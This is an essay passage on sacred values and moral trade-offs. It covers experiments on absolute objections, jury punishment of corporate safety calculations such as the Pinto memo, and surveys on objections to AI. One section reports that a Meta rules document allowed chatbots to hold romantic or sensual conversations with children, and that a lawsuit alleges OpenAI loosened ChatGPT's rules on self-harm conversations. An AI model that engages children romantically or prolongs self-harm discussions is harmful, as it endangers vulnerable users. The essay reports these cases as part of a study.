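They asked 49 people to play a regulator deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The possible harms ranged from a rare stomach ache to the extinction of several wild species, and the possible benefits from higher profits for farmers to halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries. For each pairing, the participants said whether the wheat was acceptable only if there was no harm at all, which Baron and Leshner counted as an absolute objection. This is how often they would approve the wheat when the benefit was certain:

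| Chance of harm | Approval without an absolute objection | Approval despite an absolute objection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

The right-hand column shows that people approve a risk of something they have just called unacceptable, and do so more often as the risk shrinks. Because they might have treated one in ten million as zero, Baron and Leshner ran another experiment that also varied the number of harms, from 1 to 125. Those who held a value absolutely still accepted fewer actions overall, but the number of harms influenced them about as much as it influenced everyone else, which is the opposite of quantity insensitivity.

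Baron and Leshner's summary of protected values as "strong opinions, weakly held" overstates how weakly people hold them. Even when the benefit was certain and the risk was one in ten million, people with an absolute objection turned the wheat down more often than not. The results support the narrower claim that people who say "never" usually have in mind a harm of a certain size and likelihood, and become more willing to bargain when the harm is well below that level.

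The same results raise a difficulty for regulators, because a rule that accepts a small risk each time will almost certainly cause the harm over enough decisions. A person might approve each of a million driverless-taxi rides, at a tiny risk per ride, and then reject a report that states how many deaths they will cause in total.

### The same people, a different question

Bartels and Medin, in *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, showed that people's answers depend heavily on the format of the question. In one of the stories they gave 74 students, a dam threatens 20 species of fish. Opening the dam for a month each year would save them but wipe out some species downstream.

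Half the students had to name the largest number of extinctions they would cause by opening the dam to save the 20 species. As is usual with this standard test, students who called causing extinctions unacceptable whatever the benefits named lower numbers than students who didn't. Some people in such studies won't open the dam if it would wipe out even one species, though all 20 then die. The other half of the students said yes or no to opening the dam if it would wipe out 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 species. In this half, students with the absolute value accepted more extinctions downstream than those without it, and so saved more species on balance.

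Bartels and Medin think the first format draws attention to the act of killing fish, while a series of numbers implies that some trade is appropriate and draws attention to the total. In an analogy they borrow from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, a person may be reluctant to sell an heirloom at any price, but once they decide to sell, they may feel that the same respect for it obliges them to get the best price possible.

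Jonathan Baron has pointed out that a student who answers yes to all five questions gets the top score for sensitivity to quantity, but may just prefer to act regardless of the numbers. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that people with sacred values care more about consequences than others do, but good evidence that quantity insensitivity isn't a fixed property of sacred values. Changing the form of the question was enough to remove it.

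### Paying kidney donors

Baron and Leshner, like Bartels and Medin, had fewer than a hundred participants in each experiment. In *Paying for Kidneys?*, Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2019) put a real policy question, whether to pay kidney donors, to 2,666 Americans whom a survey firm had selected to match the adult population. Such payments are illegal in nearly every country. At the time, about 95,000 people in the United States were waiting for a kidney, and several thousand died each year for lack of a donor.

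Respondents first read about the shortage and the law. Each then considered one of eight randomly assigned systems for paying donors. The systems differed in the amount ($30,000 or $100,000), the form of payment (cash or benefits such as tax credits and tuition vouchers) and who paid (a public agency or the patient). Respondents chose between their assigned system and the current one five times, as the assumed number of transplants rose from 19,000 a year (about the current figure) to 38,000 (enough to meet the annual need).

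Support averaged 57% with no extra transplants and about 70% when the system met the whole need. Behind this gentle slope were people who behaved very differently:

- 46% supported payment at every level, even when it produced no extra kidneys.
- 21% opposed it at every level.
- 18% began as opponents and switched to support once the gain was large enough.
- 4.5% went the other way, and most of the rest followed no such simple pattern.

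Elias and colleagues asked each person about five numbers of transplants in rising order. This risked the problem that Bartels and Medin identified, because a rising series suggests that the number ought to matter. To check, Elias and colleagues ran a separate survey in which each person saw only one number, and support rose with the number of transplants at a very similar rate.

It is tempting to say that the 21% hold the body sacred and the 18% do not. The model that Elias and colleagues used to design the survey shows why that doesn't follow. A person supports a payment system if

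Π + ϱ × Q ≥ 0

where Π is how much they like or dislike the arrangement itself, Q is the number of extra transplants and ϱ is the weight they give to each one. Take someone whose dislike is −50 and who adds 1 for every thousand extra transplants. At the most generous level in the survey, with 19,000 more transplants, the total is −50 + 19 = −31, and this person says no every time. They would say yes at 50,000. Someone who would refuse at any number gives exactly the same five answers. So the 21% is an upper limit on the share of absolute opponents of that system. The same caution applies to people who oppose a use of AI however well it performs, if a survey describes only modest gains.

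The survey also tested whether opponents would give up money for their principles. Elias and colleagues offered most participants an extra $1 if they let the researchers give $1 to a foundation that favours compensating donors. As expected, people who had opposed payment throughout were less likely to agree (21%, compared with 43% of everyone else). But more than half of the others also turned down the extra $1, so refusing it was a poor sign of moral conviction.

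Neither the amount nor the form of the payment affected support, but who paid did. When a public agency paid, support rose from 64% if there were no extra transplants to 77% if the whole need was met. When the patient paid, it rose from 49% to 63%. So a publicly funded system that produced no extra transplants had about as much support as a patient-funded one that ended the shortage. People's main objection to the patient-funded system was that it would be unfair to patients, presumably because only the rich could pay.

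### Which values yield

These experiments suggest that people's willingness to trade off a sacred value depends most on what it is traded for. Absolutists who grew angrier when offered money softened when their adversary gave up something sacred. When Baron and Leshner's participants thought of exceptions to their own absolute values, they mostly traded lives for lives or species for species, although earlier questions had prompted them to think of such trades. People usually saw nothing immoral in cutting one programme they held sacred to spare another. A city that wants residents to accept driverless taxis would probably do better to compare the deaths the taxis cause with the deaths they prevent than to offer each household a rebate.

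People are also more willing to compromise a sacred value when the risk to it is low. Approval of the wheat rose only gradually as the risk shrank, though, and most absolute objections held even at a risk of one in ten million. An agency therefore can't expect opposition to vanish once a risk falls below some official limit.

Evidence is mixed on whether it matters who makes the offer. Support for kidney payments changed by about 15 points depending on who would pay. In the peace deals, though, money backfired whether it came from the enemy or from the United States, a friendly government in the settlers' case. The kidney survey asked about fairness between patients, which depends on who pays. The settlers had been asked to give up land that many of them thought was not theirs to sell, whoever the buyer was.

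Identity may help explain why a material benefit angered absolutist settlers and refugees, while people answering a web questionnaire about wheat sometimes set aside their absolute objections. Di Battista and colleagues found that the values Italians refused to compromise for money differed with their politics, and that the left was more willing than the centre and right to give up loyalty, authority and purity. In brain scans by Berns and colleagues, people who were more active in churches, parties, clubs and other organisations showed a larger response in the rule-retrieving region to statements they would not give up for money. Both findings are correlations, so to test whether identity matters, researchers would have to take one trade-off and vary only whether it affects the respondent's group.

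The largest gap in the evidence is whether people hold their values more firmly in front of an audience. Nearly all of these participants answered in private, to researchers who would not tell their neighbours or congregations. A settler who softens their position on a questionnaire may not admit it at a public meeting, where others can punish them for it.

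## Moral outrage and the punishment of those who calculate

Most people in these experiments could respond only by ticking a box, but jurors can order a company to pay millions of dollars. Lawsuits over unsafe cars show how jurors use that power when they learn that someone weighed lives against money.

The parts of moral outrage (anger, harsh judgement and the wish to punish) are only loosely correlated. Among the politically active students Tetlock and colleagues questioned, anger and harsh judgement had a correlation of 0.52, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Each had a correlation below 0.4 with wanting to cut off contact. A large number of angry comments is therefore weak evidence that many people want somebody dismissed.

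Suppose a car's fuel tank catches fire in a minor crash. An owner who expected a better car is disappointed and may buy another make next time. Someone who sees photographs of the burns may feel disgust, which doesn't need a culprit. Disgust often accompanies outrage, though, and Tetlock and colleagues included it in one of their outrage scores. If the engineers should have noticed the flaw and didn't, people blame them for negligence but may still think them decent. People are more likely to feel outrage if they believe somebody knew about the flaw and sold the car anyway.

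### What outrage is for

Tetlock and colleagues follow the sociologist Émile Durkheim in treating outrage as the defence of a shared moral order. On this account, people punish an offender to show themselves and others that the rule still stands. That would explain why the students who were angriest also tended to think worse of an official who merely tolerated the offence. It also fits the cleansing results. Among students who had just gone through the list of taboo purchases, those who felt more outrage were also keener to volunteer against the sale of adoption rights (a correlation of 0.44). If outrage only relieved anger, the angriest students should have felt less need to do more.

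People may also punish to deter. Jurors often say that they want to send a company a message, but they rarely choose an amount that would deter efficiently. That amount depends on how much harm the company did and how likely it was to get away with it. In one case against General Motors (GM), the jury instead looked at the company's advertising budget and annual profit. Viscusi (2002) gave mock jurors model instructions for setting punitive damages and found the jurors unwilling or unable to follow them. Jurors may still want to deter, even if they are bad at calculating the amount needed.

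A third account is that outrage signals the trustworthiness of the person who expresses it. Jillian Jordan and colleagues tested this in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* (2016), using games played for real money. Players could pay to punish someone who had treated a stranger selfishly. Other players then trusted punishers with more money than non-punishers, and punishers returned more of it. When players could help the victim instead, they punished less, and observers took punishment as a weaker sign of trustworthiness. This is good evidence that punishing can earn trust, but it doesn't show that people punish for that reason. A juror who fills in a survey alone also has little reputation to gain.

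The three accounts are compatible, but they differ on what should calm people down. People who mainly want to deter a company should relax once it has fixed the product, while a repair without any admission of wrongdoing may not satisfy those who are defending a rule.

### What mock jurors did to a careful company

In *Corporate risk analysis* (2000), the economist Kip Viscusi tested whether jurors punish a company merely for weighing safety against cost. He gave each of 489 jury-eligible Americans one version of a story about a fatal car accident. The carmaker had decided against a change to the electrical system that would have prevented ten expected deaths at a cost of $40 million, or $400 per car. A court had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation, and the company had since corrected the design. After reading standard jury instructions, participants said whether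 they would also award punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant, and how much.

In one version the company did no analysis, because it thought any risk was insignificant. In others it compared the cost of the change, $4 million per life saved, with a lower value per life, and concluded that the change wasn't worth making. A sequel with 206 people added two more versions. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, sets out the results:

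| What the company did | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000, the amount of the court award | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, the safety regulator's figure at the time | No lower | $10 million |
| Sequel: a staff engineer's analysis, which the company says it never used | 89% | $3 million |
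| Sequel: an analysis, with an explanation of how such studies had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

The analysis changed how much people wanted the company to pay, but hardly changed how many wanted to punish it. The company that valued life most highly paid the most. Viscusi suggests that the $3 million figure served as an anchor, because jurors who wanted to tell the company it had valued life too low had to name a higher number.

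Viscusi also blames hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an event was more predictable than it was. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun points out that hindsight bias cannot easily explain the differences between versions, since everyone read about the same accident. Viscusi had no evidence that people who read about an analysis thought the accident had been more likely. MacCoun suggests the results may instead reflect a clash between the values behind risk analysis and ordinary ideas of justice.

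People may have reacted to what each company knew rather than to the calculation. The company with an analysis expected ten deaths and accepted them, whereas the company without one believed the risk was insignificant. People and the law usually treat harm as worse when someone causes it knowingly. To isolate the effect of calculating, a study would need a company that knew about the ten deaths and rejected the change without putting a value on the lives lost.

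The analysis in the story was also sound only by the standards of its day. The Department of Transportation now values a statistical life at $14.2 million, and at that value the change would easily have been worth making. The jurors who thought $3 million was too low were closer to the current figure than the company was.

In the last version in the table, participants read that earlier studies had led to stronger doors and better stability controls, and that the company had chosen other changes that might save more lives for less money. This makes the taboo trade-off closer to a tragic one. Awards fell back to the level for a company that had done no analysis. Tetlock's work on reframing would predict this drop, but the company's explanation may also just have made it look more conscientious.

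### The Pinto memo

The best-known case of a company putting a price on its customers' lives is largely a misunderstanding. Ford began selling the Pinto, a small, cheap car, in 1970. According to the appeal court's opinion in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (Tamura, 1981), another car hit a stalled Pinto from behind on a California freeway in 1972, and the Pinto burst into flames. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns. Her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived but was severely disfigured. A jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages.

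By then, Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) had told the public that Ford's own crash tests had shown before production that rear-end collisions would rupture the fuel system. The magazine also printed figures from an internal memo, under the title *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977). The benefits of a safer fuel system were

180 deaths × $200,000 + 180 serious burns × $67,000 + 2,100 burned vehicles × $700 = $49.5 million

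and the costs were

12.5 million vehicles × $11 = $137.5 million.

Ford prepared the figures in the Pinto memo in response to a regulation proposed by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency. In the popular story, Ford worked out that it would be cheaper to let Pinto drivers burn and pay their families than to spend $11 per car on the tank. But the memo dates from 1973, three years after the Pinto went on sale, so it cannot have determined the car's original design. Its heading refers to a rollover test, while the Pinto lawsuits were about rear-end collisions. The 12.5 million vehicles were the annual sales of all manufacturers, including light trucks. The $200,000 came from NHTSA's 1972 calculation of what a road death cost society, not from an estimate of what Ford would pay in court, although Viscusi attributes it to court awards.

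The legal scholar Gary Schwartz corrected the story in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) reports his comparison of the Pinto's safety record with those of other cars. Each year there were 7.0 fatal accidents involving fire per million Pintos, compared with 7.3 for small cars generally and 6.8 for all vehicles. The Pinto's overall death rate was 8.7% below the average for its class in 1975 and 4.7% below it in 1976. However, its rate of deaths in rear-end collisions with fire was about a fifth higher than that of comparable cars. Schwartz warned against reading too much into that comparison, partly because it included the Volkswagen Beetle, which has its engine at the back instead of its fuel tank.

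Schwartz's correction doesn't clear Ford. In 1971 its engineers identified several changes that might have made the tank safer, and the company chose to wait until the regulator settled on a standard. The memo's economics were also poor. With its other figures unchanged, the safer design would have been worth its cost if a death were valued at more than about $690,000, well below what economists later estimated. But Schwartz does show that the memo was not a decision to let Pinto drivers die. MacCoun still repeated the popular story nine years later, writing that Ford had rejected an $11 alteration to each Pinto on the basis of the analysis.

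Two weeks before the Grimshaw case went to the jury, California's Supreme Court endorsed a test of product design that encourages manufacturers to weigh risks against benefits. But Schwartz thought many companies were afraid to do so because jurors still found it unconscionable.

### An incentive to write nothing down

In 1973 a GM engineer, Edward Ivey, valued each death at $200,000 and estimated that preventing every death from fuel fires would be worth about $2.20 per new car. He added that "a human fatality is really beyond value, subjectively". His memo turned up in at least two trials. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages to six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu, after hearing that GM could have moved the fuel tank for $8.59 per car. "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them," one juror told Reuters. Viscusi repeated Ivey's calculation with $7 million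 per death, a typical estimate at the time of the trial, and found that a safer tank was worth $77 per car, which would have justified the cost of moving it.

Viscusi thinks that car companies learned to stop doing cost-benefit analyses of safety. In 2014 GM recalled millions of cars because a faulty ignition switch could cut the power while someone was driving. GM's 315-page report on the affair didn't mention any study of the switch's safety. A company memo had told staff to avoid words such as "defect", "dangerous", "problem", "deathtrap", "you're toast" and even "safety". Viscusi calculates that a recall would have cost about $100 million and prevented at least 13 deaths, worth $118 million at the official value of a life at the time, so even this minimal calculation would have favoured a recall.

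He concedes that nobody has shown that fear of lawsuits caused GM's silence. He also chose court cases in which a company had done an analysis and lost, so they cannot show whether companies without one fare any better. In his own experiment, 85% of people wanted to punish the company that had done no analysis, so skipping the analysis offers limited protection.

Viscusi proposes a legal safe harbour. If a company's analysis followed federal methods, used the Department of Transportation's value of life, and found that a safety feature was not worth its cost, the company could show the analysis to the jury but the victim's lawyers could not introduce it. A company that found a feature worthwhile and left it out anyway would get no protection. Companies would then have much less reason to avoid putting their analyses in writing. But the rule would also keep relevant evidence from jurors unless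 the company chose to share it. Viscusi also assumes that jurors are mistaken. If MacCoun is right that they hold different values, it is less obvious that the law should overrule them.

Another remedy is to let judges set punitive damages. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi reports that state judges made fewer errors about risk than jurors and were less inclined to demand zero risk. The legal scholar Richard Lempert, in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, disputes a related study that Viscusi wrote with Reid Hastie. According to MacCoun, Lempert found that judges and jurors in that study showed about the same hindsight bias once he allowed for differences in how the researchers questioned the two groups.

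### Written rules at AI companies

AI companies have a harder time keeping quiet than car makers do, because the staff and contractors who train a chatbot need written rules and examples of acceptable answers. In August 2025, Reuters reported on a Meta document of more than 200 pages, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*. Among other things, it allowed Meta's chatbots to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, but said that the examples were errors that contradicted its policies and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. The next day, Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation, and later that month 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies to warn them against harming children.

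The document's contents are therefore not in dispute. It was not a cost-benefit analysis, and the reporting doesn't establish that anyone at Meta weighed children's safety against profit. Many readers probably inferred such a trade-off, since it is hard to see why else a company would allow its chatbots to flirt with children. The written rule also made it difficult to blame a malfunction. People tend to be less outraged by an algorithm's decision than by a person's, but people had written and approved these rules. A chatbot that flirted with children without written permission would still have caused plenty of anger, and nobody seems to have tested how much the document added.

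The evidence in lawsuits is less settled. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They alleged that the company had squeezed months of safety testing into a week to launch a model ahead of a Google product. Their amended complaint alleged that OpenAI had also weakened its written rules for its models so that ChatGPT would continue conversations about self-harm that it had previously been told to refuse. OpenAI denied responsibility for the death. A complaint presents one side's reading of a company's documents, and the Pinto memo shows how badly such a reading can mislead. A company might change a rule to keep a suicidal person talking because it wants to keep a customer or because it wants to help, and the rule's wording alone may not show which.

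An AI company that fears juries could do as GM did and write rules too vague to quote. That would probably make its chatbots less safe, because contractors would have to guess what the rules meant. If Viscusi's sequel is a guide, a company would do better to record which harms each rule is meant to prevent, including harms from refusing to answer. The record would only help if preventing those harms was the company's real reason for the rule.

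### How long outrage lasts

The Pinto's bad reputation lasted decades longer than the car. A 1991 Hollywood film used the story, and Forbes listed the Pinto among the worst cars of all time in 2004. Damages were cut much sooner. The judge in the Grimshaw case reduced the punitive damages from $125 million to $3.5 million, and the award in the Malibu case fell from $4.8 billion to about $1 billion in seven weeks. In 1980 an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over another Pinto fire, in a trial where the main issue was how the company had handled its recall.

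Outrage did change what happened to Pintos. NHTSA opened an investigation in August 1977, the month the Mother Jones article came out, and ten months later it announced that it intended to use its existing power to order a recall. Ford then agreed to repair about 1.4 million cars. But the agency did not recall most other small cars with similar tanks, and it had adopted its industry-wide fuel-system standard in 1973, before the scandal.

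Something similar may be true of chatbots. In October 2025, two months after the Meta story, California's governor signed a law requiring safeguards in companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance. The scandal may have made the bill harder to oppose, but lawmakers could act that quickly because a state senator had already introduced it in January.

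## Whether objections to AI rest on principle or performance

A company whose chatbot has caused a scandal usually promises to improve it. The promise may satisfy people who objected to what the chatbot did, but not people who object to using a machine for the task at all.

*Performance or Principle* (2025), by the Harvard researchers Simon Friis and James Riley, distinguishes objections to AI that fade as the system improves from those that remain however well it performs. A patient who refuses an AI diagnosis because the program misses tumours has a performance-based objection, and has no reason to refuse once the program misses fewer than doctors do. A Catholic who believes that only a priest can hear confession has a principle-based objection, which would remain even if a program gave wiser advice.

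A person can object to AI on grounds of both principle and performance. An objection on principle need not involve a sacred value. Someone may object to AI-written condolence letters on principle and still tolerate them if they save a charity enough money. The value is sacred only if no benefit would persuade that person to accept the letters.

To tell the two kinds of objection apart, a researcher would ideally improve a system's performance, change nothing else, and see who still objects. Participants would have to believe in the improvement, and they would have to give something up by refusing the system. No study so far seems to meet all these conditions.

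### Better and cheaper machines

Friis and Riley surveyed 2,357 American adults, each of whom rated ten occupations from a set of 940. Respondents first said whether AI, "given current capabilities", should assist the people in a job or take over its core tasks completely. They then imagined an AI that outperformed humans at those tasks "at a much lower cost", and answered again. *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026) reproduces the questions.

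A majority supported automating 30% of the occupations with current AI, and 58% of them with the better and cheaper AI. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* presents this as good news for businesses, since acceptance should grow as their models improve.

That may be too optimistic, because 30% and 58% are shares of occupations, not people. If support for automating a job rises from 45% to 55%, the job gains majority support, although the net change is only one person in ten. A moderate shift in opinion could therefore account for all of the roughly 270 additional jobs. Friis and Riley also changed quality and price together, so it is unclear how much quality mattered. For some people, the price change could even have worked against the effect of quality, just as money reduced absolutists' support in the peace-deal experiments.

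The other 42% of occupations still lacked majority support. They include nuclear reactor operators, sports physicians and bakers, according to *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), an article that the Shanghai university SUFE republished. Few Americans probably hold baking sacred, so some respondents may have objected because they doubted that a machine would do the job better, and others because they worried about bakers losing work.

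Respondents were much happier with AI as an assistant. About 94% favoured using current AI to help human workers, and nearly 96% favoured a more advanced version. Riley warns that such answers are easy to give while automation is still hypothetical. The survey also didn't ask people about their own jobs.

Workers who considered their own occupations mostly raised practical worries. In Stanford HAI's *What workers really want from artificial intelligence*, a survey of 1,500 people in 104 occupations, 45% doubted that AI was accurate and reliable, 23% feared losing their jobs and 16% worried about a lack of human oversight. Doubts about accuracy are objections to performance, but the fear of losing a job fits neither principle nor performance, because it grows as AI improves.

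### Repugnance as a limit on markets

The economist Alvin Roth has long argued that repugnance can limit a market as firmly as cost or technology. He calls a transaction repugnant if some people want to take part in it and others, whom it would not directly harm, want to stop them. Kidney sales are the standard example. His February 2026 blog post, *Are some applications of AI repugnant?*, extends the idea to AI and reproduces some of Friis and Riley's results.

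Friis and Riley measured repugnance with seven statements, including "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines". They averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 7 for each occupation. These are the scores at the two ends of the list:

| Most repugnant to automate | Score | Least repugnant to automate | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
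| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

An occupation counted as morally repugnant to automate if its average rating was above the neutral midpoint of 4 by more than the margin of error. About 12% of occupations met this test. Each occupation had only about 25 ratings, so the margins are wide. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 1.5, the margin would be about 0.6 points, and an occupation that averaged 4.5 would not count. A survey with more ratings per occupation would probably find more than 12%.

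The claim that these jobs stay off-limits however good AI becomes also rests mainly on respondents agreeing with statements to that effect. Friis and Riley described only one improved AI, so they could not test whether more people would accept a still better one.

Roth's definition suggests that the scale may be mixing repugnance with other objections. Suppose a lonely man wants an AI therapist and a company wants to sell him one. A neighbour who would ban the service finds it repugnant in Roth's sense, while one who only wants a human therapist for herself has an ordinary preference, and the market can serve both her and the man. Either neighbour, or anyone who dislikes being deceived, could agree with another statement on the scale, about feeling betrayed on learning that an AI was involved. The high score for athletes also has a simpler explanation, since many people probably think a robot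 sprinter would be pointless, whether or not they think it would be wrong.

Repugnance can still greatly affect who keeps a job. The occupations the public wants to protect from AI tend to pay more, and they employ a disproportionate number of White and female workers. Friis and Riley warn that this resistance could therefore worsen economic and racial inequality, while partly reducing inequality between men and women.

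### Opponents who say that no benefit would move them

Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, asked Americans more directly whether their opposition depended on results. They first examined 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Moral language was about as common in headlines about AI as in those about vaccines and genetically modified food, and it surged after the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. But headlines show how journalists write and may not reflect much of what their readers think.

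The surveys used representative samples and covered applications such as AI-generated art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Between 6% and 44% of participants opposed them, depending on the application. Most of these opponents said that their view would not change if the AI proved beneficial, that the scale of its use made no difference, and that it would be wrong everywhere. An earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reported that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for three of the four applications, all except chatbots.

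If just over half of the opponents are immovable, they make up about 3% of the public for the least opposed application and 22% for the most opposed, so this finding does not mean that most people oppose AI on principle. Introducing Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, her co-author Michael Inzlicht stresses that those who moralize AI are a minority "despite how loud they are".

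People who moralized one AI application also tended to moralize the others, so a single underlying score described their attitudes best. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues take this as a sign of a general moral sentiment about AI. Such a sentiment is compatible with opposition varying widely between applications, because the person most opposed to chatbots may also be the most opposed to AI companions, even if everyone objects more to companions than to chatbots.

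The best evidence that these attitudes matter is that they predicted behaviour in a later task. The researchers invited participants back 75 and 573 days after the surveys and gave them grading work in which they could benefit from using AI. Participants whose earlier moralization scores were one standard deviation higher used AI 42% less. The researchers measured the attitude first, so participants could not have invented it to excuse their behaviour in the task. But the researchers did not change anyone's attitude, and people who moralize AI may also use it less because they are less practised with it or less confident in its answers.

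Opponents typically gave practical reasons for their views. Inzlicht draws a strong conclusion from this in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence*: when someone's reasons for opposing AI keep collapsing, "You're watching someone feel." Tetlock's survey on organ markets gives him some support, since most opponents of those markets still objected after being told to assume that the problems they cited would not arise. Still, a person can object to AI on principle and also sincerely believe that it makes too many mistakes, and showing that the belief about mistakes is wrong is no evidence against the objection on principle.

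### What makes a use of AI unacceptable

The surveys above show how many people object, but not which features of an application they object to. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, using 100 applications and a sample of 589 Americans. Each person considered 12 applications and ticked any of five qualities that applied: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, and reducing accountability. They then rated how acceptable each application was, from 1 to 7. Letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons received the lowest rating, 1.31.

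The five qualities together predicted 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability between applications. Risk and benefit alone predicted 69.6%. For the 40 applications that organisations would use, the estimated equation was

acceptability = 5.92 − 1.64 × risky + 1.05 × beneficial − 2.27 × dishonest − 2.62 × unnatural − 0.99 × less accountable

where each quality stands for the share of people who ticked it. Suppose that for an AI system that decides on parole, 80% of people tick "risky", 30% "beneficial", 10% "dishonest", 60% "unnatural" and 60% "reduces accountability". The predicted rating is

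5.92 − 1.31 + 0.32 − 0.23 − 1.57 − 0.59 = 2.5,

which is well into the unacceptable half of the scale. Now suppose that the system improves so much that only 20% think it risky and 80% see a benefit. The prediction rises to 4.0, exactly neutral. Even if nobody thought it risky and everybody saw a benefit, the prediction would be only 4.6. To get much further, the system would have to seem less unnatural, less dishonest or more accountable, and better parole decisions might do nothing for any of these.

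This calculation assumes that people will judge an application that improves the same way they judge one that was always better, which Eriksson and colleagues did not test. The estimate for benefit was also not statistically significant among these 40 applications. More generally, people who dislike an application may tick every bad quality on the list. To reduce this effect, Eriksson and colleagues averaged the ticks of people who accepted an application with the ticks of those who rejected it. The five qualities then predicted 46.6% of the variation, which is much lower but still substantial.

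Even the objection that something is unnatural may not be permanent. People who had used an application tended to find it more acceptable and less unnatural than people who had not. Familiarity may weaken the objection, or the people who felt it most strongly may have avoided the application. If familiarity is the cause, some objections based on principle will fade over time for reasons that have little to do with performance.

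Reactions also depend on what the AI does with a moral rule. Most research before 2025 found that people did not want machines to make moral decisions, because they thought such decisions required a human mind and human compassion. In the five studies reported in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026), however, people rated AI above humans when its only role was to enforce a moral rule that somebody else had already set, such as a company's ban on child labour among its suppliers. They thought a machine was less likely to have ulterior motives. Landes and Francis (2026) conclude in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* that people may also welcome AI advice on moral questions, within limits. Much of the older aversion may therefore have been to machines using their own discretion rather than to any use of machines in moral matters.

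### What "nothing would change my mind" can mean

An opponent of AI who says that no benefit would change their mind may not hold a sacred value. People can give that answer without sacrificing anything, and Baron and Leshner's participants often approved small risks of harms they had just called unacceptable however large the benefit.

How the question is asked also affects the answers. In *Why (not) use AI?*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) asked 197 people about ten uses of AI, from telemarketing to medical advice. Each person said whether somebody should develop the system, then completed a sentence about when they would switch to the opposite view. About half of the answers mentioned how well the system worked, and only 7% amounted to saying that nothing would change the person's mind.

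The 7% isn't comparable with the result of a survey in which most opponents were immovable, because it covers supporters as well as opponents. The question format also matters. People who have to finish the sentence "Lawyer AI should be developed if..." will probably think of some condition, whereas people offered "no matter what" can tick it without further thought. Bartels and Medin's fish experiment showed a similar effect of format. However, Mun and colleagues found that people who appealed to a rule, such as that children need human teachers, were more likely to reject an application than those who weighed costs against benefits. Appeals to rules appeared in 30% of the answers about an AI schoolteacher and 8% of those about AI computer support.

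The grading task is some evidence that not all such answers are insincere, since people with high moralization scores gave up a real advantage. But they used AI 42% less, rather than refusing to use it at all, as people do with acts they consider absolutely wrong, such as selling a child.

Opponents may also not believe what the survey asks them to assume. Eriksson and colleagues compared people who found an application acceptable with those who found it unacceptable. The two groups largely agreed on which applications were riskier (a correlation of 0.69) but hardly agreed on which were beneficial (0.20). An opponent who sees no benefit in AI art may be unable to imagine the large benefit a question describes, and so may answer about the AI they know. Researchers could check this by asking participants afterwards whether they believed the description, or by showing them a track record.

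For some jobs, it may not make sense to assume that a machine could outperform a human. If a widow wants the attention of another human being from a funeral director, no machine can provide it better than a human. She would object to a machine however much it improved, so her objection counts as principle-based, though she might describe it as a complaint about the quality of the service.

People may also object to AI because they distrust whoever runs it. In *Social Status and the Moral Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*, Schenk, Müller and Keiser (2024) had 578 people judge tasks such as cancer diagnosis. Participants found AI more morally acceptable in a high-status organisation than in a low-status one. Someone who distrusts technology companies may say "never" to a company's program because the benefits described in a survey don't make the company honest, but might accept the same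 program from a public hospital. A different owner or an independent inspector might persuade this person, though a better program would not. A policymaker who mistook the objection for the defence of a sacred value would give up too early.

Sacred values are usually shared within a moral community, so if opposition to AI were a sacred value, certain communities should be firmly against it. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, found little sign of that. They analysed the answers of 40,960 people in 24 countries to the World Values Survey, which asks whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Among those who chose one or the other, about 57% said good. The best predictor of the answer, by a wide margin, was whether a person thought science and technology make the world better.

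Flanders and Nungsari also sorted respondents into eleven groups by social position and by values on matters such as religion, family, authority and immigration, leaving out their views on AI. The share with a favourable view of AI ranged only from 49% in one religious and traditional group to 62% in a secular, individualist one, and several other religious groups were near the top of that range. Group membership explained just 0.7% of the variation between individuals, so people who share a moral outlook evidently do not share a view of AI. But the question was about AI in general, and a community that is comfortable with AI overall might still unite against an AI priest.

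### How much better an AI judge would have to be

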